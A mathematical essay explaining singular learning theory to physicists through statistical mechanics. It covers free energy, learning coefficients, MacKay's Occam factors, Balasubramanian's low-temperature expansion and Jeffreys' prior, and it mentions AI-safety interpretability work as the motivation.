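# Statistical physics as a way into singular learning theory

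## Bayesian learning written as statistical mechanics

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics about Bayesian inference in models with redundant parameters. Neural networks are the best-known example, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so no amount of data can single out one correct setting. Sumio Watanabe, now at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project in Japan, built the theory in papers from 1999 onwards and a 2009 book. His proofs use algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define, and few of them will be familiar to physicists. Physicists will know most of his terms, though, because they come from statistical physics, including free energy, partition function, inverse temperature and phase transition.

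Researchers in AI safety now use singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training, and they try to recruit physicists. How much a physicist can do with the terminology alone therefore has some practical importance.

### The posterior as a Gibbs distribution

Take $n$ independent observations $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from a true distribution $q(x)$ that nobody knows. A model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each value of a parameter $w$ with $d$ components. The prior $\varphi(w)$ is a probability density over parameters, which the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability that $p(x|w)$ gives to the whole sample, $\prod_i p(X_i|w)$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and normalises. The result is the posterior, the density that says how plausible each parameter is given the data:

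$$p(w|X^n) = \frac{p(X_1|w)\cdots p(X_n|w)\;\varphi(w)}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int p(X_1|w)\cdots p(X_n|w)\;\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Turning this into physics takes one definition, the empirical loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood over the sample:

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(X_i|w).$$

Multiply both sides by $-n$ and exponentiate, and the likelihood comes back as $\prod_i p(X_i|w) = e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Put that into Bayes' rule:

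$$p(w|X^n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}.$$

A Gibbs distribution gives a state of energy $H$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The posterior is therefore exactly a Gibbs distribution over parameters, with energy $H(w) = nL_n(w)$ and inverse temperature 1. The prior is the weight each parameter has before it is multiplied by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The normalising constant $Z_n$ is the partition function, and the free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$.

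Raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$ gives the tempered posterior, proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. At $\beta = 0$ the tempered posterior equals the prior, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it concentrates on the parameters that fit the sample best. Some physicists instead take $L_n$ as the energy and call the sample size $n$ the inverse temperature, which leaves the exponent the same. However, increasing $\beta$ leaves the energy landscape unchanged, while increasing $n$ adds data, which changes it.

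For theoretical physicists curious about machine learning, Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, set out the whole dictionary:

| Statistical mechanics | Learning theory |
|---|---|
| random interaction $J$ | random data $X^n$ |
| observable $w$ | parameter $w$ of the model |
| random Hamiltonian $H(w, J)$ | minus log likelihood $H(w, X^n) = nL_n(w)$ |
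| weight $\varphi(w)$ of each state | prior distribution |
| equilibrium state | posterior distribution |
| partition function | marginal likelihood |
| free energy | stochastic complexity |

(He divides the free energy by $\beta$, which makes no difference at $\beta = 1$.)

Watanabe's physical example in the first row is a spin glass, a magnet in which each pair of spins interacts with its own random strength $J_{ij}$. Physicists call this randomness quenched disorder because the strengths stay fixed while the spins settle into equilibrium. A data set plays the same role, since its observations are drawn at random and then stay fixed while the posterior distributes its weight over the parameters. Learning theorists average the free energy over possible data sets, just as physicists average it over the interactions.

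The partition function has a meaning in learning that it lacks for a magnet. At $\beta = 1$, $Z_n$ is the probability that the model, prior included, gave to the data that came in, and as a function of the data it integrates to one. Hence its name in statistics, marginal likelihood, and hence the habit among Bayesians of preferring the model with the lower free energy. The ratio $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the next observation. Taking logs and averaging, Watanabe obtains an exact relation between the free energy and the generalisation error $G_n$, the relative entropy from the true distribution to the model's prediction:

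$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n] - S,$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the true distribution. A physicist differentiates the free energy with respect to the external field to get the magnetisation. Here the step from $n$ to $n+1$ does the job of the derivative, and it gives the error on new data.

The tradeoff between energy and entropy also carries over to Bayesian learning. In his lecture notes, Franklyn Wang proves that the Boltzmann distribution minimizes expected energy minus temperature times entropy (Wang, in *Inference and statistical physics*). It follows that the posterior at $\beta = 1$ minimizes expected $nL_n$ plus the relative entropy from the prior, and the minimum value is the free energy. Wang also points out that the energy of any one state is easy to compute, but the partition function usually is not.

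Singular learning theory holds the number of parameters $d$ fixed and lets the number of samples grow, whereas spin-glass theory takes the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of spins goes to infinity. Watanabe grants that a thermodynamic limit makes sense for learning machines with a homogeneous structure, such as an output linear in the parameters, but he warns that it may not exist for layered networks with complicated singularities. He studies something closer to a small system at very low temperature, where the shape of the energy function around its minimum determines the system's behavior.

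### Regular and singular models

Let $L(w)$ be the loss averaged over the true distribution, $w_0$ a parameter that minimises it, and $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ the excess loss. The energy averaged over data sets is $nL(w_0) + nK(w)$, so $nK(w)$ corresponds to the energy above the ground state. With $n$ samples, only parameters with $K(w)$ of order $1/n$ or less have appreciable posterior weight.

A model is regular, for a given true distribution, if the minimising $w_0$ is unique and the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ there is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Otherwise it is singular. (Some writers ask for these properties at every parameter and not only at the best one; Watanabe's definition, relative to the truth, is the more useful here.)

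Estimating the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian with known variance 1 is a simple regular problem. If the true mean is $\mu_0$, then $K(\mu) = (\mu - \mu_0)^2/2$, a parabola with one minimum. Completing the square in the empirical loss gives $nL_n(\mu) = nL_n(\bar X) + n(\mu - \bar X)^2/2$, where $\bar X$ is the sample mean. With a smooth prior, the posterior is close to a Gaussian of width $1/\sqrt n$, like the position distribution of a harmonic oscillator at temperature $1/n$. The Gaussian integral contributes a factor $\sqrt{2\pi/n}$ to $Z_n$, and so $\tfrac12 \log n$ to the free energy.

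Now let a model predict a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $y = abx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with two parameters $a$ and $b$. It is a neural network with one linear hidden unit. Suppose the true slope is zero, so that $y$ is pure noise. Then

$$K(a,b) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,a^2b^2,$$

which vanishes whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The best parameters fill both coordinate axes, a pair of valleys that cross at the origin. At a point $(a, 0)$ away from the crossing, the loss has curvature $\mathbb{E}[x^2]a^2$ in the $b$ direction and none along the valley. At the origin it has no curvature at all; the potential there is purely quartic. A Gaussian approximation fails, since it calls for dividing by the determinant of the curvature matrix and that determinant is zero all along the valleys.

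Collecting more data does not fix this. The notes *Regular and Singular Models* reproduce Watanabe's pictures of a singular model's posterior for twelve independent datasets. Even at $n = 1000$, the posterior has stretched shapes that differ from dataset to dataset. Singular models are also common. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as singular. Watanabe's rule of thumb is that a model with hierarchical layers or hidden variables is singular.

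### The free-energy formula

For regular models statisticians have long had the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. It approximates the free energy by the loss of the best fit plus $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. Watanabe's central theorem replaces it with a formula that also covers singular models:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + R_n .$$

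Here the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity $m$ is an integer between 1 and $d$. The remainder $R_n$ is random but stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the BIC. The theorem requires that the parameters lie in a compact set, that the log-likelihood ratio be an analytic function of them, and that its variance be no larger than a constant times its mean near the optimum. If the variance condition fails, the free energy can grow differently.

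Both middle terms come from a volume, and no algebra is necessary to see it. In Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to the field for mathematicians, the learning coefficient enters through the prior probability of the set of parameters with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ this volume behaves as

$$v(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

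Set $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the resolution that $n$ samples afford, and take minus the logarithm. Out come $\lambda\log n$ and $-(m-1)\log\log n$. For the Gaussian mean the surviving set is an interval of length proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $K = a^2b^2$ on a square it is a neighbourhood of the two axes with area of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ again, although there are two parameters, and $m = 2$. (The constant in front of $a^2b^2$ in the regression problem changes neither number.)

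The first term, $nL_n(w_0)$, is the total loss we would incur on this sample if we already knew the best parameter, $w_0$. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, this is the loss of the true distribution, which no model can beat on average. The term grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually outweighs the other terms.

The prior spreads its probability over all parameters, and only a share of order $n^{-\lambda}$ falls on those that remain plausible after $n$ observations. This adds $\lambda\log n$ to the free energy. A regular model has to determine all $d$ parameters, and each adds $\tfrac12\log n$. A singular model can leave some combinations of parameters undetermined without losing accuracy, so its total is smaller.

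The $\log\log n$ term is a small reduction in the free energy from the extra volume where valleys cross. In the $abx$ model with $n$ equal to one million, the two middle terms sum to $6.9 - 2.6 = 4.3$, compared with 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters. The remaining term, $R_n$, depends on the prior density near the optimum, the finer shape of the loss there, and the random draw of the data. For realistic $n$, $R_n$ can easily be as large as the $\log\log n$ term, which makes the multiplicity hard to detect in any experiment.

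The formula also applies to separate regions of parameter space, which is its main attraction for people who study training. If the space is divided into regions, each with its own best parameter $w_k$ and coefficient $\lambda_k$, Watanabe's 2024 review shows that, to leading order, the total free energy is the smallest value of $nL(w_k) + \lambda_k\log n$ over the regions. Suppose one of two regions has a loss higher by 0.01 and a learning coefficient lower by 5. It holds most of the posterior until $n$ reaches about 4,200, after which most of the posterior shifts to the more accurate, more complex region. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition. He adds that the region with the lowest free energy may not have the lowest generalisation error.

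Researchers in developmental interpretability look for jumps of this kind in neural networks during training, hoping to learn when and how internal structure forms. They use the formula because the learning coefficient measures the complexity of a solution as a single number, and they can estimate a local version of it around the parameters training has reached. Levine acknowledges a gap in the argument. The theorem concerns Bayesian posteriors, but networks learn by gradient descent, and no one yet knows whether the same geometry governs both.

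### Where algebraic geometry comes in

Nothing so far has called for algebra except two claims taken on trust, that the volume always follows the law above and that the free energy follows from the volume even when the data are random. Watanabe's route to both is a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of variables $w = g(u)$, possibly in several overlapping patches, after which $K$ is a plain product of even powers in each patch:

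$$K(g(u)) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} u_j^{2k_j}.$$

The prior density, multiplied by the Jacobian of the change of variables, becomes a positive function times $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The learning coefficient is then the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all coordinates and patches, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that share this value within one patch. The loss $a^2b^2$ is already in the right form, with $k = (1,1)$ and $h = (0,0)$. The ratio is $\tfrac12$ for both coordinates, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$.

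That was a lucky case. The 2012 paper also works through $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, which comes from a neural network with three parameters. There Watanabe needs four patches, each with its own substitution, to find $\lambda = 3/4$. Finding such substitutions is hard even for specialists. Mathematicians have exact coefficients for particular families, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, but each family needed its own analysis. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) call explicit resolution "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". They present what they believe to be the first deterministic algorithm that works for every polynomial in two variables, though a language model has far more than two parameters.

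A newcomer therefore has to learn a large body of unfamiliar mathematics before the proofs make sense, and even then has no general recipe for the final calculation. It is less clear how much this keeps people out. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, lists both algebraic geometry and statistical physics among the backgrounds that suit the work (MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*). It requires neither, and the mentors write that they give priority to applicants who can get machine-learning experiments running quickly. Evidently, much of their work doesn't require Hironaka's theorem.

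The answer depends on what the physicist wants to do, and there are four different jobs.

1. Reading the formula: explaining each term, and predicting from losses and learning coefficients which region of parameter space will hold the posterior.
2. Calculating $\lambda$, and if possible $m$, for a given loss function.
3. Proving the formula for random data. The energy is $nL_n$ and not its average, and near a valley of minima the fluctuations from one data set to another are as large as the energy differences that matter, so a calculation with the average loss alone does not settle the question.
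4. Measuring $\lambda$ in a trained network, where nobody can write down the true distribution. Researchers do this by sampling from a tempered posterior, a procedure that requires no resolution of singularities, although, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out, the usual sampler has no guarantee of convergence.

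## Occam factors and Balasubramanian's low-temperature expansion

In the 1990s, before Watanabe's first papers on singular models, two physicists derived the regular case of the free-energy formula using mathematics no harder than a Gaussian integral. One was David MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). A flexible model can always fit a sample better than a rigid one, so an analyst cannot use quality of fit to choose between a straight line and a cubic. MacKay instead compares models by their marginal likelihood $Z_n$, which he calls the evidence.

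Suppose the model has one parameter, the prior is uniform over an interval of width $\Delta_0 w$, and the posterior has a single peak of width $\Delta w$. Then the integral for $Z_n$ is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL_n(\hat w)} \times \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w},$$

where $\hat w$ is the parameter that fits the sample best. MacKay calls the ratio of widths the Occam factor, after the principle that one should not make an explanation more complicated than necessary. With a prior width of 10 and a posterior width of 0.1, the factor is 1/100, and it adds $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats, to the free energy. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) One can think of the model as a hundred submodels, of which one survives the data. A rival without the parameter has the lower free energy unless the extra parameter raises the best-fit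 likelihood more than a hundredfold.

In a regular model the posterior width shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the data halves the width, which adds $\log 2$ (0.7 nats) to the penalty for each parameter. A width of $c/\sqrt n$ therefore contributes $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant, and $d$ parameters contribute $\tfrac d2\log n$, the penalty in the BIC. Coding theory gives the same result. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), a sender transmitting a regular model's parameters can round them to a grid of spacing $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the message an overhead of $\tfrac d2\log n$. MacKay considered the two accounts equivalent. In a blog exchange, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he recommended speaking of energy and entropy, of description lengths, and of log-likelihoods plus Occam factors.

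MacKay also describes the Occam factor as the accessible volume of parameter space after the data arrive, divided by the accessible volume before. That description also holds for singular models, with a penalty of $\lambda\log n$. Only the $1/\sqrt n$ width is specific to the regular case. For example, if a model predicts $y = w^2x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 and the true slope is zero, then $K(w) = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[x^2]w^4$ and the posterior width is of order $n^{-1/4}$. After 10,000 observations the width is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a regular model, and the penalty for the parameter is only $\tfrac14\log n$.

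MacKay expected the Gaussian approximation to improve as data accumulate, because of the central limit theorem, but it never does in the $w^2x$ model. For models with several equivalent best parameter settings, such as a network whose hidden units can be relabeled, he advised multiplying the evidence by the number of settings. That correction does not work for a continuous valley of best settings, because the valley contains infinitely many.

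### Model selection at temperature 1/n

Vijay Balasubramanian wrote *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (1996) to make model selection accessible to physicists. He had biophysical learning in mind, such as a fly estimating the statistics of its surroundings from the little data on its retina. He takes $L_n(w)$ as the energy and $1/n$ as the temperature. The data add a random amount to the energy of each state, as defects do in a disordered material, and this amount averages to zero over data sets.

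Balasubramanian uses Jeffreys' prior, which is the density $\sqrt{\det J(w)}/V$, where $J(w)$ is the Fisher information matrix and $V$ is the integral of $\sqrt{\det J}$ over the parameter space. The matrix $J(w)$ measures how quickly the distribution $p(x|w)$ changes as $w$ moves. For small $\delta$, the relative entropy between the distributions at $w$ and at $w+\delta$ is about $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}J\delta$.

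Balasubramanian assumes that the sample has one best fit $\hat w$, away from the edge of the parameter space, that all other local minima lie higher by a fixed margin, and that $J$ is positive definite at $\hat w$. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives of $L_n$ at $\hat w$ must be positive definite as well, since he divides by its determinant. He expands the exponent in powers of $w-\hat w$ and changes units, setting $\phi = \sqrt n\,(w-\hat w)$. The change of units multiplies the integral by $n^{-d/2}$. In the new units the quadratic part of the exponent no longer grows with $n$, while the cubic part shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and the quartic part as $1/n$. What remains at low temperature is a Gaussian integral with small corrections, which he generates by differentiating with respect to a source, a standard trick in statistical mechanics. The result is

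$$F_n = nL_n(\hat w) + \frac d2\log n - \frac12\log\frac{\det J(\hat w)}{\det H(\hat w)} + \log\frac{V}{(2\pi)^{d/2}} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The term of order $n$ is the energy at the saddle point and measures how accurately the family describes the data. Fluctuations around the saddle point produce the $\log n$ term, which grows with the number of parameters because each parameter fluctuates.

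MacKay's sketch leaves the terms of order 1 vague. The volume of parameters that fit the data well is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, and the volume of parameters that are nearly indistinguishable from $\hat w$ given $n$ observations is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det J}$. The ratio of the first volume to the second is large if the family contains many distinguishable distributions close to the truth, and Balasubramanian calls such a family robust. If the family contains the truth, $H$ approaches $J$ as data accumulate and the robustness term goes to zero. For the spin models in *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* (2017), which uses the same expansion, $H$ and $J$ are equal for any data. The other term, $\log V$, favours families that contain fewer distinguishable distributions overall.

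The formula can be checked on the Gaussian mean. With a prior interval of width 10 and 100 observations, $J$ and $H$ are both 1 and $V$ is 10. The three terms after the loss are $2.3 + 0 + (2.3 - 0.9)$, or 3.7 nats. MacKay's ratio of widths gave 4.6 nats for the same problem because he used the standard deviation, 0.1, as the width of the peak. A box with the same height and area as a Gaussian peak is $\sqrt{2\pi}$ standard deviations wide.

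### The forecast of phase transitions

Phase transitions in physics come from competition between energy and entropy, which in inference corresponds to competition between accuracy and simplicity. Balasubramanian therefore expected that in some systems, simple, robust saddle points would dominate the posterior at small $n$ and more accurate ones would take over at large $n$. He pointed out that this could happen within a single model family, while a learner is only fitting parameters. He gave no example, although he thought examples would be easy to build.

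Suppose one saddle point has a loss 0.01 higher than another but is a thousand times more robust, as measured by the volume ratio. Both belong to the same family and have positive curvature in all $d$ directions, so their $\tfrac d2\log n$ terms cancel in the comparison. The more robust saddle point has more posterior weight while $0.01\,n < \log 1000 \approx 6.9$, which holds up to about 690 observations. The posterior odds go from ten to one in its favour to ten to one against it over about 460 observations. With a fixed number of parameters this is a smooth crossover. Balasubramanian spoke of singularities in the partition function as a function of $n$, but a sharp transition would need some further limit.

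In Watanabe's version of the transition, the two regions can also differ in their learning coefficients, so the simple region's advantage grows as $\log n$ and can last longer. Researchers have since observed such transitions in a small network, the toy model of superposition. Balasubramanian was right about the mechanism, but his expansion contains only the part of this advantage that does not grow with $n$.

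### Flat directions and collective coordinates

Balasubramanian saw that $H$ might have zero eigenvalues and called this the most important difficulty. He thought it especially likely when the true distribution lies outside the family. In the examples here, it arises when the true distribution lies inside the family and the family is more complex than it needs to be.

His remedy is the method of collective coordinates, which physicists use when symmetry makes the energy constant along some direction. One chooses new parameters so that some run along the flat set and the others across it. The integral along the flat set contributes its volume, and the integral across it is Gaussian. He left worked cases to later publications, so here is an example. Suppose a model predicts $y = (a^2+b^2)x$ plus unit noise and the true slope is 1. The best parameters form the circle $a^2+b^2=1$, and near it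 the loss is $K \approx 2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2](r-1)^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. The angle contributes a factor of $2\pi$ and the radius contributes a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the free energy contains $\tfrac12\log n$, where the BIC would have $\log n$.

If the flat set is smooth and $r$-dimensional, and the loss is quadratic in the directions transverse to it, collective coordinates give $\lambda = (d-r)/2$. This derivation of a singular learning coefficient uses no algebraic geometry.

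Return now to $y = abx$ with zero true slope, where the flat set is the two coordinate axes. Along the $a$ axis the curvature across the valley is $\mathbb{E}[x^2]a^2$, so the Gaussian integral over $b$ gives a factor proportional to $1/(\sqrt n\,|a|)$. The remaining integral along the valley is

$$\int \frac{da}{|a|},$$

which diverges at $a = 0$. The volume that the method calls for is infinite, though $Z_n$ is certainly finite. Changing coordinates doesn't help, because no smooth change of coordinates turns a cross into a single line. Nor can one start from the zero eigenvectors of the curvature matrix at the origin. They span the whole plane, and treating the plane as flat would remove the $\log n$ term altogether. (One can cut the integral off near $|a| = 1/\sqrt n$, and the logarithm that comes out is the source of the $\log\log n$ term, but by then one is doing a different calculation.)

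Crossings are too common for a physicist to ignore. According to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), the set of neural network weights that represent the true model is not a manifold, because it has singular points. In *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, Sun and Nielsen (2019) explain that Balasubramanian's formula does not fit deep networks because the determinant of $J$ may be zero, which leaves its logarithm undefined, and the integral $V$ may diverge. They give the example of two hidden units with the same input weights, where shifting output weight from one unit to the other leaves the function unchanged. The number of directions that matter varies from place to place, and they warn that coordinates separating those directions from the flat ones may not exist even in a small neighbourhood.

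Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula for the learning coefficient at many smooth points of the flat set and notes that the result is an upper bound on the model's coefficient $\lambda$. It is an upper bound because $\lambda$ is the smallest value over all the best parameters, and a singular point may have a smaller value than the smooth points. For $abx$, the smooth points give the right $\lambda$ but the wrong multiplicity. For the loss $(a^2-b^3)^2$, whose flat curve has a cusp at the origin, smooth points give $1/2$ and the cusp gives $5/12$.

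### What Jeffreys' prior removes

In a companion paper, *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, Balasubramanian objects to uniform priors because they depend on the choice of coordinates. A prior uniform in $x$ and $y$ is not uniform in the polar coordinates $r$ and $\phi$, though the family of distributions is the same. He argues that an analyst with no prior information should treat all distributions, rather than all parameters, as equally likely.

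Balasubramanian counts distributions by asking how well $n$ observations could tell two of them apart. The probability of mistaking one for the other falls off roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is their relative entropy, so each parameter is surrounded by a small cell of others that the sample can't distinguish from it. He covers the parameter space with these cells and gives each the same weight. In a regular model the cell volumes all shrink as $n^{-d/2}$, so their ratios converge and the limit is Jeffreys' prior.

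This argument also relies on positive definite $J$. In the $w^2x$ model, cells away from zero have width of order $n^{-1/2}$, but the cell around $w=0$ has width of order $n^{-1/4}$. Equal weight per cell means that the density near zero falls relative to the rest, and in the limit it vanishes. Jeffreys' prior is indeed proportional to $|w|$ here, and

$$\int |w|\,e^{-n\mathbb{E}[x^2]w^4/2}\,dw \;\propto\; n^{-1/2}.$$

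With a prior that is positive at zero, the parameter's complexity penalty is $\tfrac14\log n$. Under Jeffreys' prior it is $\tfrac12\log n$, as in a regular model. The first penalty is smaller only because the cell at zero is large, and Jeffreys' prior removes this effect by weighting all cells equally.

The same thing happens in general. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities and that $\lambda$ is then at least $d/2$. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) gives both this bound and the upper bound $\lambda \le d/2$ for a prior that is positive somewhere on the set of true parameters. For a hidden unit with a tanh activation, $y = a\tanh(bx)$, whose true slope is zero, a positive prior gives $\lambda = 1/2$. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to $\sqrt{\det J}$, which behaves as $|a||b|^3$ near the origin, so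 the ratios $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ are 1 and 2 and $\lambda = 1$. If the model contains the truth, the generalisation error of a Bayesian learner is $\lambda/n$ to leading order, so Jeffreys' prior doubles the error in this example.

For $y = abx$ things are worse. The Fisher matrix is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[x^2]\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is $a^2b^2 - a^2b^2 = 0$ for every $a$ and $b$. The prior vanishes everywhere, $V$ is zero, and the recipe gives zero divided by zero. The two parameters index a one-dimensional family, the slopes $c = ab$, and a one-dimensional family has no area to distribute. One could start again with $c$ as the only parameter, and then the model is regular and the valleys are gone.

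Balasubramanian's choice of Jeffreys' prior is consistent and reasonable for comparing families of distributions, but it is a poor choice for studying neural networks. Singular learning theory is about the extra volume of parameters behind simple functions, and Watanabe writes that Jeffreys' prior makes the generalisation error far larger and destroys the advantage of hierarchical models. He adds that in practice people put ridge or lasso penalties on the weights, and the corresponding priors are positive at the singularities. Coordinate independence is not an argument against these priors, since $\lambda$ does not change when one transforms a prior along with the parameters.

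### The four jobs

The expansion is excellent preparation for reading the free-energy formula. A physicist who has worked through it knows where each term comes from and why the posterior can concentrate in a different region as data accumulate. The expansion must be corrected by replacing $d/2$ with a $\lambda$ that varies from region to region.

The method can calculate $\lambda$ for smooth flat sets with quadratic walls, but not at crossings. Some simple crossings do not require a resolution of singularities, though. If $K$ is a product of two factors in separate parameters and the prior factorises too, Hirose's product rule gives $\lambda$ as the smaller of the two factors' coefficients, and the multiplicities add when the coefficients are equal.

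Random data cause no trouble in regular models, because Balasubramanian expands around the best fit to the actual sample. He also defines an idealised quantity without the randomness, which he calls the razor:

$$R_n = \frac1V\int \sqrt{\det J(w)}\;e^{-nD(w)}\,dw,$$

where $D(w)$ is the relative entropy from the truth to $p(x|w)$. He calls this the quenched approximation, although spin-glass theorists use the word for averaging $\log Z_n$, and he averages the energy instead. The two differ. By convexity, $nS - \log R_n$ is never smaller than the average free energy, where $S$ is the entropy of the true distribution. For the Gaussian mean it is too large by half a nat. He shows that the logarithms of the razor and of the posterior agree in the limit after division by $n$, which is too coarse to fix a term of order $\log n$.

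That half a nat is harmless in a regular model. In the $abx$ model, noise moves the best-fitting slope from zero to some $\hat c$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the best fits to a real sample lie on the hyperbola $ab = \hat c$. The hyperbola has no crossing, but it passes within about $n^{-1/4}$ of the origin, where the posterior is about as wide as the curve's radius of curvature. A Gaussian approximation across the valley fails there, and the expansion offers no way to control the error.

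For measurement, Balasubramanian has nothing to offer, but MacKay does. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, counts an effective number of parameters,

$$\gamma = \sum_a \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_a$ are the curvatures of the data error (not learning coefficients) and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight penalty. A direction counts as 1 if the data determine it and as 0 if the prior does. Under some assumptions about the curvatures, the penalty in the free energy grows as $\tfrac\gamma2\log n$, so $\gamma/2$ does the job of $\lambda$. MacKay trained a hundred small networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem and found an extremely good correlation between the evidence and the test error. The correlation was much poorer when he forced all weights to decay at the same rate.

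This count has two problems when applied to a modern network. First, Sun and Nielsen show that the rank of a Fisher matrix estimated from a sample is at most the number of observations times the number of outputs. For a network with a million weights, one output and 10,000 observations, at least 99 per cent of the eigenvalues are therefore zero, whatever the network has learned. Second, curvature does not detect quartic walls. At the origin of the $abx$ model both curvatures vanish and $\gamma$ is zero, but the correct penalty is $\tfrac12\log n$ minus the small $\log\log n$ correction.

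## Calculating learning coefficients of small loss functions with physicists' methods

The volume of low-loss parameters depends on the directions in which the loss grows quartically, which MacKay's count leaves out. Physicists typically use the density of states to get from volumes to partition functions, and with it the learning coefficient of many small loss functions can be calculated in a few lines of scaling arguments. To avoid data noise, the calculation uses the averaged excess loss $K(w)$ as the energy and $n$ as the inverse temperature.

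### From volumes to partition functions

Take again the prior volume $v(t)$ of the parameters with $K(w)\le t$. Its derivative $\rho(t) = v'(t)$ is the density of states, and $\rho(t)\,dt$ is the prior probability of an excess loss between $t$ and $t+dt$. Grouping parameters by energy turns an integral over many dimensions into an integral over one:

$$Z(n) = \int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw = \int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\rho(t)\,dt .$$

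Suppose that $v(t) = c\,t^\lambda$ for small $t$, so that $\rho(t) = c\lambda t^{\lambda-1}$. Larger values of $t$ contribute an exponentially small amount. Substituting $s = nt$ gives

$$Z(n) \approx c\lambda\, n^{-\lambda}\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda-1}e^{-s}\,ds = c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Minus the logarithm of this contains $\lambda\log n$. If the volume carries an extra factor $(\log\frac1t)^{m-1}$, the same substitution turns it into $(\log n)^{m-1}$, and the $-(m-1)\log\log n$ of the free-energy formula follows. The average of $nK$ over the Gibbs distribution is $-n\,d\log Z/dn$, which tends to $\lambda$. So $\lambda$ is also the mean energy in units of the temperature.

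*Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024), a set of lecture slides for mathematicians, gives two further definitions of the same number. One is the largest $s$ up to which $K^{-s}$ is integrable. The other uses the zeta function $\zeta(s) = \int K^s\varphi\,dw$, which equals $\int t^s\rho(t)\,dt$. The part of the second integral near $t=0$ contributes a multiple of $1/(s+\lambda)$, so the zeta function has a pole at $s=-\lambda$.

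For a quadratic well in $d$ dimensions, the set $K\le t$ is a ball of radius $\sqrt t$. Its volume grows as $t^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. For $K = x^4$, the set is an interval of half-width $t^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Physicists already use the second result to study magnets. *Classical heisenberg antiferromagnet away from the pyrochlore lattice limit* explains that each quadratic mode of a classical magnet contributes a factor $T^{1/2}$ to the partition function and each quartic mode a factor $T^{1/4}$. A quartic mode therefore adds $k_B/4$ to the heat capacity instead of $k_B/2$, and Monte Carlo simulations can detect the difference.

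Both examples are cases of power counting. Suppose that multiplying each $w_i$ by $t^{a_i}$ multiplies $K$ by $t$. Then the set $K\le t$ is a shrunken copy of the set $K\le 1$, with $t^{a_1+\dots+a_d}$ times its volume, so $\lambda$ is the sum of the weights $a_i$. For $K = x^2+y^4$ the weights are $1/2$ and $1/4$, so $\lambda = 3/4$. (The sum also follows because $Z$ factorises when $K$ is a sum of functions of separate parameters.) The scaling argument assumes that the set of all $w\in\mathbb{R}^d$ with $K\le1$ has finite volume.

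### Two valleys that cross

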